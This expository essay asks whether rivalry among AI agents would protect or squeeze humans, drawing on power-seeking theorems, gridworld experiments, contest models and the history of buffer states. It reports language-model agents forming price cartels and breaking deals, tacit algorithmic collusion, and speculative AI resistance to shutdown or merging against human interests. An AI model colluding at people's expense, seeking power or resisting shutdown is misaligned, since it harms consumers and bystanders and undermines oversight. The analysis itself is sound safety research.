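The smallest grid is 3 by 3, so the two agents can be in 81 combinations of positions. Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER for every combination, then the correlation between the two agents' values. A correlation of 1 means the combinations that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, and a negative correlation means those good for one tend to be bad for the other.

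When both agents had the same goals, the correlation was 1. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). In effect, the human did slightly better by leaving the work to the more capable AI.

When their goals were unrelated, the correlation fell to about −0.5. The human now did best in the centre with the AI in a corner, while the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Although neither agent wanted to harm the other, the human tended to be worse off when the AI had more options.

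Harris and Suo then gave the agents identical goals some of the time and unrelated goals the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2. So on this grid, an AI indifferent to the human was still a competitor, and ending the conflict took modestly correlated goals. The figure of 0.2 depends on how they mixed the goals, so it isn't a general threshold.

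The conflict also has a somewhat artificial source. Each agent's rewards depend on where both agents are, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. The two can therefore conflict even though they can pass through each other and share a cell. This setup is more like an AI that keeps changing what is worth having than one that takes something scarce.

A larger experiment by Harris and Suo came closer to competition for space. They put agents with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells and compared the results with and without a ban on sharing a cell. They tested short-sighted agents, with a discount rate of 0.1, and far-sighted ones, with a rate of 0.99.

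| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell banned |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban eased the conflict between short-sighted agents because it gave them a common interest in keeping apart. In one comparison, the human stayed in the same place while the AI was either in the next cell of a corridor or farther away at a junction. Without the ban, the human had more POWER when the AI was in the next cell (0.680 versus 0.653), because the AI had fewer options there. With the ban, an AI in the next cell blocked the human's way, so the human had slightly more POWER when the AI was at the junction (0.651 versus 0.640).

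The ban made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI could now stand at its entrance and keep the human inside. The AI had the most POWER exactly when it could do this. Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage appeared rather suddenly as they raised the discount rate above about 0.9.

With the ban, the correlation was −0.45 for both pairs of agents, although one pair was keeping apart and in the other the AI could trap the human. The correlation measures how far the agents' interests conflict, but not how much the human loses. Harris and Suo also published only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran, and present them as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study.

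The biggest limit of these results for the dispute about rivalry is that they involve only one AI. They support the squeeze argument's claim that a capable agent can leave a person worse off without meaning any harm, but they don't test the protection argument. A second AI might have got in the way of the first, or it might have trapped the human somewhere else.

The AI in these experiments pursued its own goals, but an AI that serves a person can cause similar losses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an AI that assists one person, the user, while another person acts in the same environment. It compares how much this bystander can influence events when the AI helps the user and when the AI does something else, and finds that the help can reduce the bystander's influence even in a very simple setting. The paper's model also has only one AI, and both people follow fixed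 policies, so the bystander never learns to resist.

### Do the theorems predict what agents will do?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such results support the usual fears about AI, and separates claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

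Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe requires AIs to want something like ruling the world, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that they would. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Most people want some money, but few would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

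One objection is that the theorems are mostly about shutdown. Resisting shutdown doesn't imply that an AI wants to disempower humanity, even though an AI that wanted to would probably resist. An AI might resist in order to keep its options open for saving whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

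Another objection uses a thought experiment in which the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 places to settle and the rest of the environment has 4, counting states predicts that a far-sighted agent with random goals would choose Dreamland 96 percent of the time. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it is wrong, because a sensible agent would see that the 96 places are all much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, including resistance to shutdown.

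Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about an agent's real goals by shuffling them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't likely to harm her just because they could, in theory, have had the opposite values and robbed her, or because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. People don't get random values from their upbringing, and Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems that can learn values reasonably well from reasonably good training.

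A supporter of the theorems could answer that counting goals is a fair starting point if we don't know what values training will produce. So the disagreement is largely about how reliably training works. Thorstad admits that training sometimes goes wrong, as when an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead, but notes that many such examples involve very simple systems.

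The squeeze argument survives much of this criticism because it needs only ordinary ambition, such as Thorstad's hope to be paid every month. An agent with scruples against robbing a bank could still outbid a town for electricity. Thorstad gives an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea as an example of harmless misalignment. One such AI is probably harmless, but a great many of them might not be.

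The objection about shuffled goals is more serious, and it affects both arguments about rivalry. If counting possible goals reveals little about the goals that training produces, the theorems don't support even a slight tendency to gather resources. Evidence for that tendency would have to come from how AI systems behave.

Turner has also become critical of the early work. In a note from May 2023, Turner described the essay on the original theorems as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner thinks rewards during training shape how a system works but don't necessarily make it want reward. Stavrianos's post now carries a similar warning. This criticism doesn't affect the proof about constant-sum games, which holds for any players that do want the rewards, but it does mean that nobody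 can infer an AI system's goals from the rewards its developers used in training.

### Many weak agents

The theorem about several players covers any number of them, even if they play badly. But it doesn't describe what mild power-seekers would do or how much they would take. Research on less ambitious agents has gone back to studying one agent at a time.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that an agent acts optimally. It shows that decision-makers tend to seek power if they are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the goal, redirects them towards different outcomes. It also shows that many kinds of decision-making are retargetable.

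One example is a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among the options it considers good enough. Suppose an agent has six possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown and five of which require it to stay switched on. A satisficer that would accept either of its two favourite outcomes chooses between them at random. Across all possible rankings of the outcomes, it stays switched on five times out of six, as often as an agent that insists on its favourite. So modest aims don't remove the tendency to keep options open. But the count shows only the direction of that tendency, not how much of a resource the satisficer would take or what it would give up to get more.

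Tarsney's work suggests that mild agents may want a different kind of power. In this account, agents have more power when they can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. With four possible outcomes, consider two kinds of control:

- **Ruling one out:** the agent can remove any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- **Favouring one:** the agent can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a chance of 1/6 each.

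An agent that is happy with any of the four outcomes except one would rather rule that one out, because it is then certain to be satisfied. If it could only favour one of the others, its chance would be 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the four would rather favour that outcome, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 by ruling out one of the others. Cases like this lead Tarsney to doubt how well power-seeking predicts behaviour.

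If mild power-seekers are easy to satisfy, they may care more about protecting what they have than about taking more. In the 12-unit example, they would defend their shares without trying to take more, and the human would keep 4 units. This would again be because the agents are mild, not because they compete with each other.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking so far: optimal behaviour under symmetrical distributions of rewards, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and small gridworlds. None of them involves a population of weak power-seekers sharing a finite resource with people who can't compete for it, and no theorem covers that case.

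Such a theorem would have to put an upper bound on the total that all the agents take, given how many there are and how mild each one is. It would also have to account for how the agents affect one another, because a rival that stops an agent from taking a unit may take that unit itself. For now, studying how the human share changes as more agents join means relying on simpler models in which the number of contenders varies.

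## When does a balance among rivals protect a party that is not competing?

### A stock that everyone draws on

Suppose *n* AI agents share a power grid of capacity 1 with a town. The agents choose at the same time how much to use, and the town gets the rest. Each agent wants a lot of capacity, but its work runs more reliably when the agents leave some free, so an agent that uses *x* earns *x* times the capacity left over.

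A lone agent that takes a fraction *x* of the capacity earns *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when it takes half. If the other agents together take *T*, an agent earns *x*(1 − *T* − *x*) and does best by taking half of what they leave, so its share equals the amount left unused. In the Nash equilibrium, all *n* agents do this, so the capacity splits into *n* + 1 equal parts, one for each agent and one left unused.

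| Agents | Each takes | All together | Left for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

Both arguments about rivalry are right about this table. Going from one agent to nine cuts the largest agent's share from a half to a tenth, as expected under the protection argument, but the share left for people falls by the same amount, as expected under the squeeze argument.

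An agent that takes a little more capacity makes the grid less reliable for everyone but bears only part of the loss. A lone agent bears all of it, so it takes less. If the nine agents acted as one, they would take half the capacity between them. Each would earn almost three times as much (1/36 instead of 1/100), and people would keep five times as much capacity. Collusion would help people here because the agents also benefit from spare capacity.

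Rivalry prevents neither dominance nor the squeeze on people if agents arrive one at a time and nobody can reverse what they take. Each agent then does best by taking half of what is left. After nine agents, the first still has half of the capacity and people have 1/512.

These agents aren't mild, since each takes as much as it profitably can. How much mildness would help depends on what kind it is. A fixed cap on each agent, like the 3 units in the earlier example of 30 agents, protects people only while the agents are few. Suppose instead that each agent subtracts 0.4 from the value of every unit it takes, perhaps because it has scruples or would rather be doing something else. Each then takes 0.6/(*n* + 1) of the capacity, the same as if 40 percent of it were locked away. Nine agents leave people 46 percent, and no number of agents leaves them less than 40 percent.

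People are protected from a crowd of agents, then, by a reason to stop that grows more important as the resource runs out. Bostrom's paperclip counter might have such a reason, because it uses extra resources only when it gives up nothing that matters to it.

The model assumes that agents benefit from spare capacity, which makes its results more favorable to people. An agent that didn't care about reliability would take everything even without rivals, and adding rivals would change only how the agents divided the supply. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI agents would exhaust a shared supply.

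### A fight over what people own

Other resources come as a single prize, such as a mine or a river dam. The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model fits these better. Suppose people own something worth *V* and *n* agents try to get it from them. Each agent spends some amount on lawyers, lobbying or weapons, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The winner takes the whole prize, no agent gets its spending back, and the owners can't defend themselves.

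If the others spend *T* in total, an agent that spends *x* expects to gain

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *T*) − *x*.

It keeps adding to its spending until another unit would raise the expected prize by only one unit. When all the agents are alike, each ends up spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and each expects to gain *V*/*n*². For a prize worth 100:

| Agents | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain | Each one's share if they divide the prize |
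|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Ten agents therefore waste nine-tenths of the prize in fighting over it. The exact amount depends on the kind of fight:

- **Taking turns:** Agents that act one after another, and see what the earlier ones spent, waste more. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), three agents in sequence use up 79 percent of the prize, compared with 75 percent for four agents acting at once.
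- **Rising costs:** If the cost of effort grows with its square, a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) halves the waste, so ten agents use up 45.
- **Decisive spending:** If the chance of winning depends on the square of spending, or a higher power, small advantages matter more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) includes a proof that two or more contenders then waste the entire prize on average.
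- **Many battles:** When a series of battles decides the winner, the contenders always waste less than the whole prize, according to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026).

This waste doesn't protect the owners, who lose the prize in every row of the table. They would still lose it if each agent valued it at 10 instead of 100, because each agent would spend a tenth as much but one of them would still win. Even if the owners could fight as well as any single agent, against nine agents they would be just one of ten equal contenders and would keep their property one time in ten.

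The waste gives the agents a reason to avoid the fight. They could all leave the property alone, but then any one of them could take it with almost no effort. They could instead divide it. Ten agents that split the prize get 10 each instead of an expected 1, so agreement multiplies their gains by the number of agents. The model does not show whether AI agents could reach and keep such a bargain.

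Leaving people alone is the better bargain for the agents only if people are worth more to them as owners. Let *b* be what each agent gains when people keep the property, for instance by trading with them. Let *d* be what each agent would pay to divide it, including the cost of overcoming resistance and policing the new boundaries. An agreement to spare people beats an agreement to divide if

*b* > *V*/*n* − *d*.

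If ten agents divide a prize of 100 equally and each loses 8 in doing so, each gains only 2. If each could gain 3 by trading with the owners instead, all ten would do better to spare them. More rivals can make sparing people more attractive, because each agent's share of the prize is smaller, provided that the gains from trade don't shrink as well. Each agent would still be tempted to break the agreement and take everything, so the others must be ready to punish any agent that does.

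### A duel with three shooters

Rivalry can also protect the weak by keeping the strong busy with one another. The best-known example is the truel, a duel among three people. Ada hits her target one time in three, Ben two times in three, and Cleo every time. They fire in turn, starting with Ada, until only one is alive. Each wants to survive, and they can't make pacts.

Ada does best by deliberately missing. If she killed Ben, Cleo would certainly kill her, and if she killed Cleo, Ben would have the next shot at her. After she misses:

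1. Ben fires at Cleo, because she would otherwise kill him on her turn.
2. He hits two times in three. Ada then has the first shot in a duel with Ben, and wins it with probability 3/7.
3. If he misses, Cleo kills him. Ada then has a single shot at Cleo and hits one time in three.

Ada's chance of surviving is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent. Ben's is 24/63 and Cleo's is 14/63. If Ada had aimed at Cleo with her first shot, her chance would have been 31 percent. *Quantum two and three person duels* explains that the weakest shooter does best because nobody aims at her until one rival is gone, and then she fires first.

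The weakest shooter can have the best chance of survival even without firing first. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral give three shooters hit rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent and choose at random who fires each shot. In the only equilibrium, everyone aims at their strongest opponent, and the chances of survival are 29 percent for the best shot, 35 percent for the middle one and 36 percent for the worst. However, the best shot is the most likely to survive over the largest range of possible hit rates, so the weak don't have a general advantage.

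This is the most encouraging of the three models for people, but it relies on the strong shooters having nothing to gain by killing the weakest one first. Suppose Ada is carrying a prize, as people would be in a contest over resources they own, and Ben and Cleo both shoot at her first. Even if she makes her best move, which is to fire at Cleo, her chance falls to 1/21, or less than 5 percent. In Amengual and Toral's version, the weakest player has at most an 8.5 percent chance if both of the others aim at it.

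Ada's survival also depends on her own ability to shoot. If she hit only one time in ten, her chance of surviving would be about 13 percent. If she could never hit anyone, it would be zero, and the others' rivalry would only affect who killed her and when.

The weak also do worse if winners absorb the losers. Amengual and Toral describe a version in which players try to convert one another to their opinions, and each convert then spreads the new opinion. With the same three success rates, the strongest opinion prevails 39 percent of the time and the weakest 23 percent. An AI that defeats a rival might likewise gain strength by running copies of itself on the rival's hardware.

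Agents with modest goals may never start fighting. Ada, Ben and Cleo fight only because each wants to be the sole survivor. If each wanted only to stay alive, all three could fire into the air forever.

### Rivals that shared the spoils

European powers in the late nineteenth century were serious rivals. France and Prussia fought a war in 1870 and 1871, and the great powers went to war in 1914. Between those wars, they divided nearly all of Africa without going to war with one another over it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming new stretches of the coast. Pairs of powers later set most of the borders by treaty.

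They came closest to fighting over it in 1898, when a small French expedition met a larger British and Egyptian force at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Both countries prepared for war, but France withdrew, and the next year they agreed on a line between their territories. Either country would have lost far more in a war than the land was worth to it. In terms of the contest model, they kept the prize without wasting it, but the people who lived along the upper Nile gained nothing from the peace.

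Ethiopia was the main exception. Emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Rivalry among the European powers helped him because they competed to sell him weapons and to influence his government. But he also had an army that could use those weapons. His victory did not protect Ethiopia permanently, and Italy conquered the country in 1936.

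Trade and treaties gave other African and Asian governments less protection than they might have expected. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) finds that governments that had only commercial agreements with the imperial powers were more likely to lose their independence than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers had embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them.

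Poland had been a recognised European state for centuries. In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria and Prussia feared that it would become too strong. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a plan for all three to take land from Poland instead. Because each of them gained, the balance of power among them held as intended, but it did not protect Poland, which was outside it.

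The Poles tried to recover by allying with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a new constitution in 1791. When Russia invaded the following year, Prussia refused to help. It valued Polish land more than the alliance, and in 1793 it and Russia each took more. In 1795 the three neighbours took what was left, and Poland ceased to be an independent state for more than a century.

### The record of buffer states

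A few famous cases might mislead, since writers remember partitions better than borders where nothing happened. Fazal's *State Death* was the first systematic study of how states disappear. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 this happened about once every three years.

The states at greatest risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found them significantly more likely to die than other states, after allowing for differences in power and alliances. Knowt's study notes on the paper put a buffer's risk of violent death at about 2.4 times that of other states, and its risk of death from any cause at about 3.1 times. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with Fazal's own summary. According to the same notes, 50 of 202 states died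 between 1816 and 2003, so most survived.

Buffer states are the closest historical parallel to bystanders between evenly matched rivals, and the rivalry made them less safe. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will take the buffer first and gain an advantage, and that neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

This fear can destroy a buffer state that both rivals would rather preserve. Suppose the buffer's independence is worth 3 to each rival. Seizing it while the other holds back is worth only 2, because occupation is expensive. Losing it to the other is worth 0, and splitting it after both try to seize it is worth 1. If a rival thinks the other will try to seize the buffer with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and trying to seize it is worth 2 − *p*. So the rival tries to seize it whenever *p* is above 1/2.

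Adding rivals makes that threshold easier to reach. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of attacking the buffer, a power facing one rival can safely hold back. A power facing seven rivals cannot, because the chance that at least one of them attacks is 52 percent. All eight powers therefore attack, even though each would prefer to leave the buffer alone and is fairly sure that any particular rival would hold back.

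Buffers could instead be in danger because their neighbours already dispute the land they sit on. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, also counted groups that governed territory without diplomatic recognition. With those groups included, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) found strong support for the claim that being a buffer is dangerous, and none for the claim that territorial disputes explain the danger. Buffers also lost more of their wars.

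Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, and Lemke found none. This weakens the argument from Ethiopia that bystanders should arm themselves. Perhaps most threatened states could not have become strong enough to make a difference against two large neighbours.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed and wrote into the United Nations Charter with its allies. Nuclear weapons and growing trade also made conquest less attractive, and Fazal thinks the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union did too. That last point supports the protection argument, but earlier rivalries had gone on for centuries without the same effect, so the balance alone can't explain the change. The norm also protected borders more than independence. For example, the Soviet Union invaded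 Hungary in 1956 and replaced its government without claiming any of its land.

### How Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, is the best historical example for the argument that rivalry can protect a party that is not competing. It lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other, and neither Britain nor France colonised it. Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, uses British and French archives to reconstruct how Siam stayed independent.

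In late 1892, as France prepared to take Siamese land east of the Mekong River, Siam's diplomats in London offered Britain a treaty. Britain would protect Siam, and Siam would give up no territory without British approval. Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, refused, partly because he feared how France would react. The Foreign Office later advised Siam to give France the land "and save the rest". When French gunboats reached Bangkok in July 1893, Britain sent no help, and Siam lost Laos.

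Britain did threaten war that month, but over two provinces close to Bangkok that Rosebery believed France was about to seize. Britain was prepared to defend the parts of Siam that mattered to it. British merchants had nearly all of Siam's foreign trade, which French tariffs would have ruined, and Britain didn't want the French army on the frontier of its Indian empire. France did not take the provinces.

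Siam was too weak to fight, and the British told one of its princes not to waste money on an army. Siam got better results by hinting that it might side with France. In July 1894 a British diplomat reported rumours that Siam was negotiating to become a French protectorate. According to Jeshurun, the Foreign Office suspected that Siamese officials had been telling the diplomat stories to frighten Britain. The new foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, was alarmed enough to review all of British policy, and soon made a joint guarantee with France his preferred aim.

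Britain and France signed their declaration in January 1896 without consulting Siam. They agreed to stay out of the central valley around Bangkok, where most of Britain's interests lay, but made no such promise about the rest of the country. Kimberley had noted earlier that guaranteeing the whole kingdom would be inconvenient, because Britain might some day want the Siamese states in Malaya. According to the reference site Country Studies, France obtained the two provinces near Bangkok in 1907, and Britain obtained four Malay states in 1909.

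So the balance preserved Siam as a country while both rivals took land from its edges. The outcome counts as protection if the measure is survival, but as a squeeze if the measure is how much territory Siam kept. Siam's own efforts also contributed to its survival, which *Survival through Reforms* (Haggard and Kang, 2025) connects with its reforms.

The inequality from the contest model helps explain why Siam's centre fared better than Poland. An independent centre was valuable to both Britain and France because it kept their armies apart, and it also gave Britain trade. Dividing it would have created the shared frontier that Britain wanted to avoid. The outer provinces offered less of either benefit, and the two rivals could take them one at a time without a war. Poland's neighbours also lost a buffer when they divided it, but they accepted shared borders in exchange for equal gains. In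 most of Africa, the European powers expected to gain little from leaving governments independent and met little resistance that their weapons couldn't overcome.

### Are AI agents like states?

People might sometimes be in Siam's position. Suppose two AI agents depend on the same power station, and each would rather have people run it than let the other control it. Both then have a reason to keep it in human hands, and if one agent threatened the operators, the operators could offer the other better terms. But this gives neither agent a reason to leave people the farmland nearby.

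In other ways, AI agents would have less reason than empires to spare people. Colonial powers needed local workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so even a conquered population had some value to them. Advanced AI agents might need none of these. They could also find it easier to divide what they take. Britain worried about a shared frontier because it would have to defend it, but software agents can divide computing power or electricity into very small amounts without having a border to guard.

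The number of agents also matters. Siam dealt with two powers, whose ministers could meet and settle the question. There could be thousands of AI agents, and in the buffer example seven rivals were enough to turn mild suspicion into a general rush. But agents that could inspect one another's code might trust one another more than Britain and France did, though they could use that trust to divide human property as easily as to protect it.

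States could also recover from conquest in a way that people might not. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and Fazal names nationalist resistance to the conquerors as an important predictor of their return. Resistance was possible because the conquered populations survived. Poles, for example, went on farming, speaking Polish and rebelling under three foreign governments. People who had lost the land and energy they needed to live could not wait a century to recover them.

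The comparison between states and AI agents also leaves out people's biggest advantage, which is that developers have at least some influence over what the agents want. Siam and Poland had no say in what their neighbours wanted. In the power grid model, people kept at least 40 percent of the capacity however many agents arrived, because each agent treated taking more as a drawback.

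## Would AI agents stay rivals, or agree at human expense?

In the contest model, AI agents gain more by dividing what people own than by fighting over it, provided that they can make a deal and keep it. But agents can also harm people together without agreeing on anything, so it is worth separating three kinds of behaviour:

- **Explicit agreement:** the agents communicate and settle on terms, such as a price or a division of territory.
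- **Tacit collusion:** the agents never discuss terms, but each competes less hard because it expects the others to retaliate.
- **Similar behaviour:** the agents act alike because they had similar training or copied one another, whatever they expect the others to do.

Only an explicit agreement requires the agents to intend a common result. It can end the balance of power, because no agent has a reason to stop a rival from taking its agreed share. Agents that collude tacitly may still join forces against a leader, but they no longer compete to offer people better terms. Similar behaviour leaves the rivalry intact but makes it less useful to people, because agents with the same biases don't correct one another.

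### Merging instead of trading

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), compared AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and work without knowing what the other side knows. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs, but it becomes harder to make sure managers serve the owners. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, since two of them could create a third AI to pursue the goals of both.

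Suppose *U*₁ measures how well an outcome serves the first AI's goals, and *U*₂ does the same for the second. The merged AI could then maximise

*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the first AI's bargaining strength. Say a field is worth 10 to the first AI as a site for solar panels, 6 to the second as a site for a data centre, and 50 to the people who grow food on it. With equal weights, the merged AI compares 5 with 3 and builds the solar panels. The 50 appears nowhere in its calculation.

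Even a rule meant to be fair could leave people with nothing. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing what a group produces, gives each party the average of what it adds to the groups it might join, so a party that adds nothing gets nothing. Owning the field helps people in such a bargain only if the AIs need their permission to use it.

Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale. This could put AIs that remain under human control at a disadvantage. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the second AI would have to accept human control too. In the earlier example of 100 AIs, the ten that advocate for people might be left out of a coalition of the other 90.

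Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AGI might also change its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining.

A large number of AI agents may not mean a large number of rivals, because copies of the same AI may not need to bargain. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that companies today benefit from size in many ways, but the difficulty of coordinating human employees limits their growth. Copies of one AGI could avoid much of that difficulty and profitably take over larger parts of the economy. They could do this without clearly defined goals, and even if every copy obeyed the same person.

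Similar agents might cooperate without communicating. In a simple example, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or attack. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both attack, while an agent that attacks a cooperator scores 5 and leaves it with 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the other agent does. But if an agent believes the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, its expected score is 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from attacking, so it cooperates when *q* is above about 71 percent. Oesterheld describes this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. If AIs reason this way, copies of one model would be the most likely to cooperate.

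### Why a deal might fail

An AI could show a rival its code to prove that it will keep a promise, but the rival would have to know that the AI is really running that code and that no hidden copy is running something else. Developers can only partly work out what a neural network will do by inspecting it, so even the real code may not show whether the AI will keep its promise. The AIs would also have to agree on *w*, and each would want more weight for its own goals.

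Owners may also make it harder for their agents to collude. A company that pays for an agent to win business has little reason to keep one that gives business away to a competitor's agent, and it can replace or retrain the agent if it notices. This deters collusion only while owners control their agents and compete with each other.

If agents were rewarded for reporting rivals, as Brin proposes, secret deals would become riskier as more agents joined. If each agent has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the deal, a deal between 2 agents stays secret 90 percent of the time, one among 20 agents 36 percent, and one among 100 less than 1 percent. But if the 100 agents are copies of only 4 models, and all copies of a model make the same choice, the deal stays secret 81 percent of the time.

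The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), makes the most detailed case that people can prevent collusion among AIs. It rests on these contrasts:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and conflicting goals |
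| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | One-off decisions that others can't see |
| Shared knowledge of these conditions | No such shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are practical and often useful for other reasons. Developers who want reliable answers already have a reason to have several different systems propose answers and others look for mistakes. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the same idea to large projects. Competing AI models propose and criticise plans, people choose among them, specialised agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

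One objection is that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way that their designers missed. Drexler replies that the argument relies on controlling what information each system has and what it can communicate with, and assumes no limit on the systems' intelligence. A system that answers one question, keeps no memory of it and can't contact the others has few ways to conspire, however intelligent it is.

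That is a good argument about systems that people assemble for a purpose, but agents competing in a market are in a very different position. They buy and sell repeatedly, can often see one another's prices, and may run on a handful of models. They can also squeeze people even if some agents refuse to take part, because one agent that leaves people alone can't stop the rest the way one honest critic can expose a false answer. In the power grid model, if one of nine agents takes nothing, the other eight take more, and people's share of the capacity rises only from a tenth to a ninth.

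### Deals that agents made and broke

AI agents make explicit agreements when they can talk. Andon Labs, which tests AI safety, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early 2026 test, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which the agents could send messages. All the models tested used the messages to negotiate price floors, although nothing in their instructions suggested it.

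Some of these deals didn't last. A later test by Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete over a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch account quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

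If three sellers agree on a price, and 300 shoppers always choose the cheapest seller and split evenly when prices are equal, each seller would earn $65 by keeping the agreement. A seller that charged a cent less would earn $192. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to break a price agreement, and shoppers benefit when one does. An agreement to divide land might be more stable, because an agent that broke it would have to fight for the extra land.

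### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can also keep prices high without communicating. In one market with four sellers, each earns 0.20 per round if they all charge the price a monopoly would choose. A seller that undercuts the others earns 0.34 for that round. If the others then compete fully, its profit falls to 0.08 per round, and after two rounds of retaliation it has lost more than it gained. Sellers that expect this may keep their prices high.

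In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether AI agents would collude. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Every round, each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each product cost 1 to supply. Sellers who competed fully would charge 1.47, and a monopoly that owned both products would charge 1.92.

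Under both sets of instructions, the agents charged more than the competitive price. When the instructions included a statement that lower prices usually bring more sales, the average price was about 1.69. When they instead reemphasized profit, prices were substantially higher, and total profits came close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit, and the average price was 1.79.

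They also tested whether the fear of a price war was part of the cause. In 3,024 cases, they reset a run to an earlier round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by almost the same amount. The agents' notes therefore had a small effect on their prices.

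Retaliation was also mild. Under the instructions that stressed profit, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent responded by cutting its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and by about 2 cents in the long run if the lower price lasted. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments. It is evidence of tacit collusion, but such a weak response would do little to deter a rival that calculated carefully.

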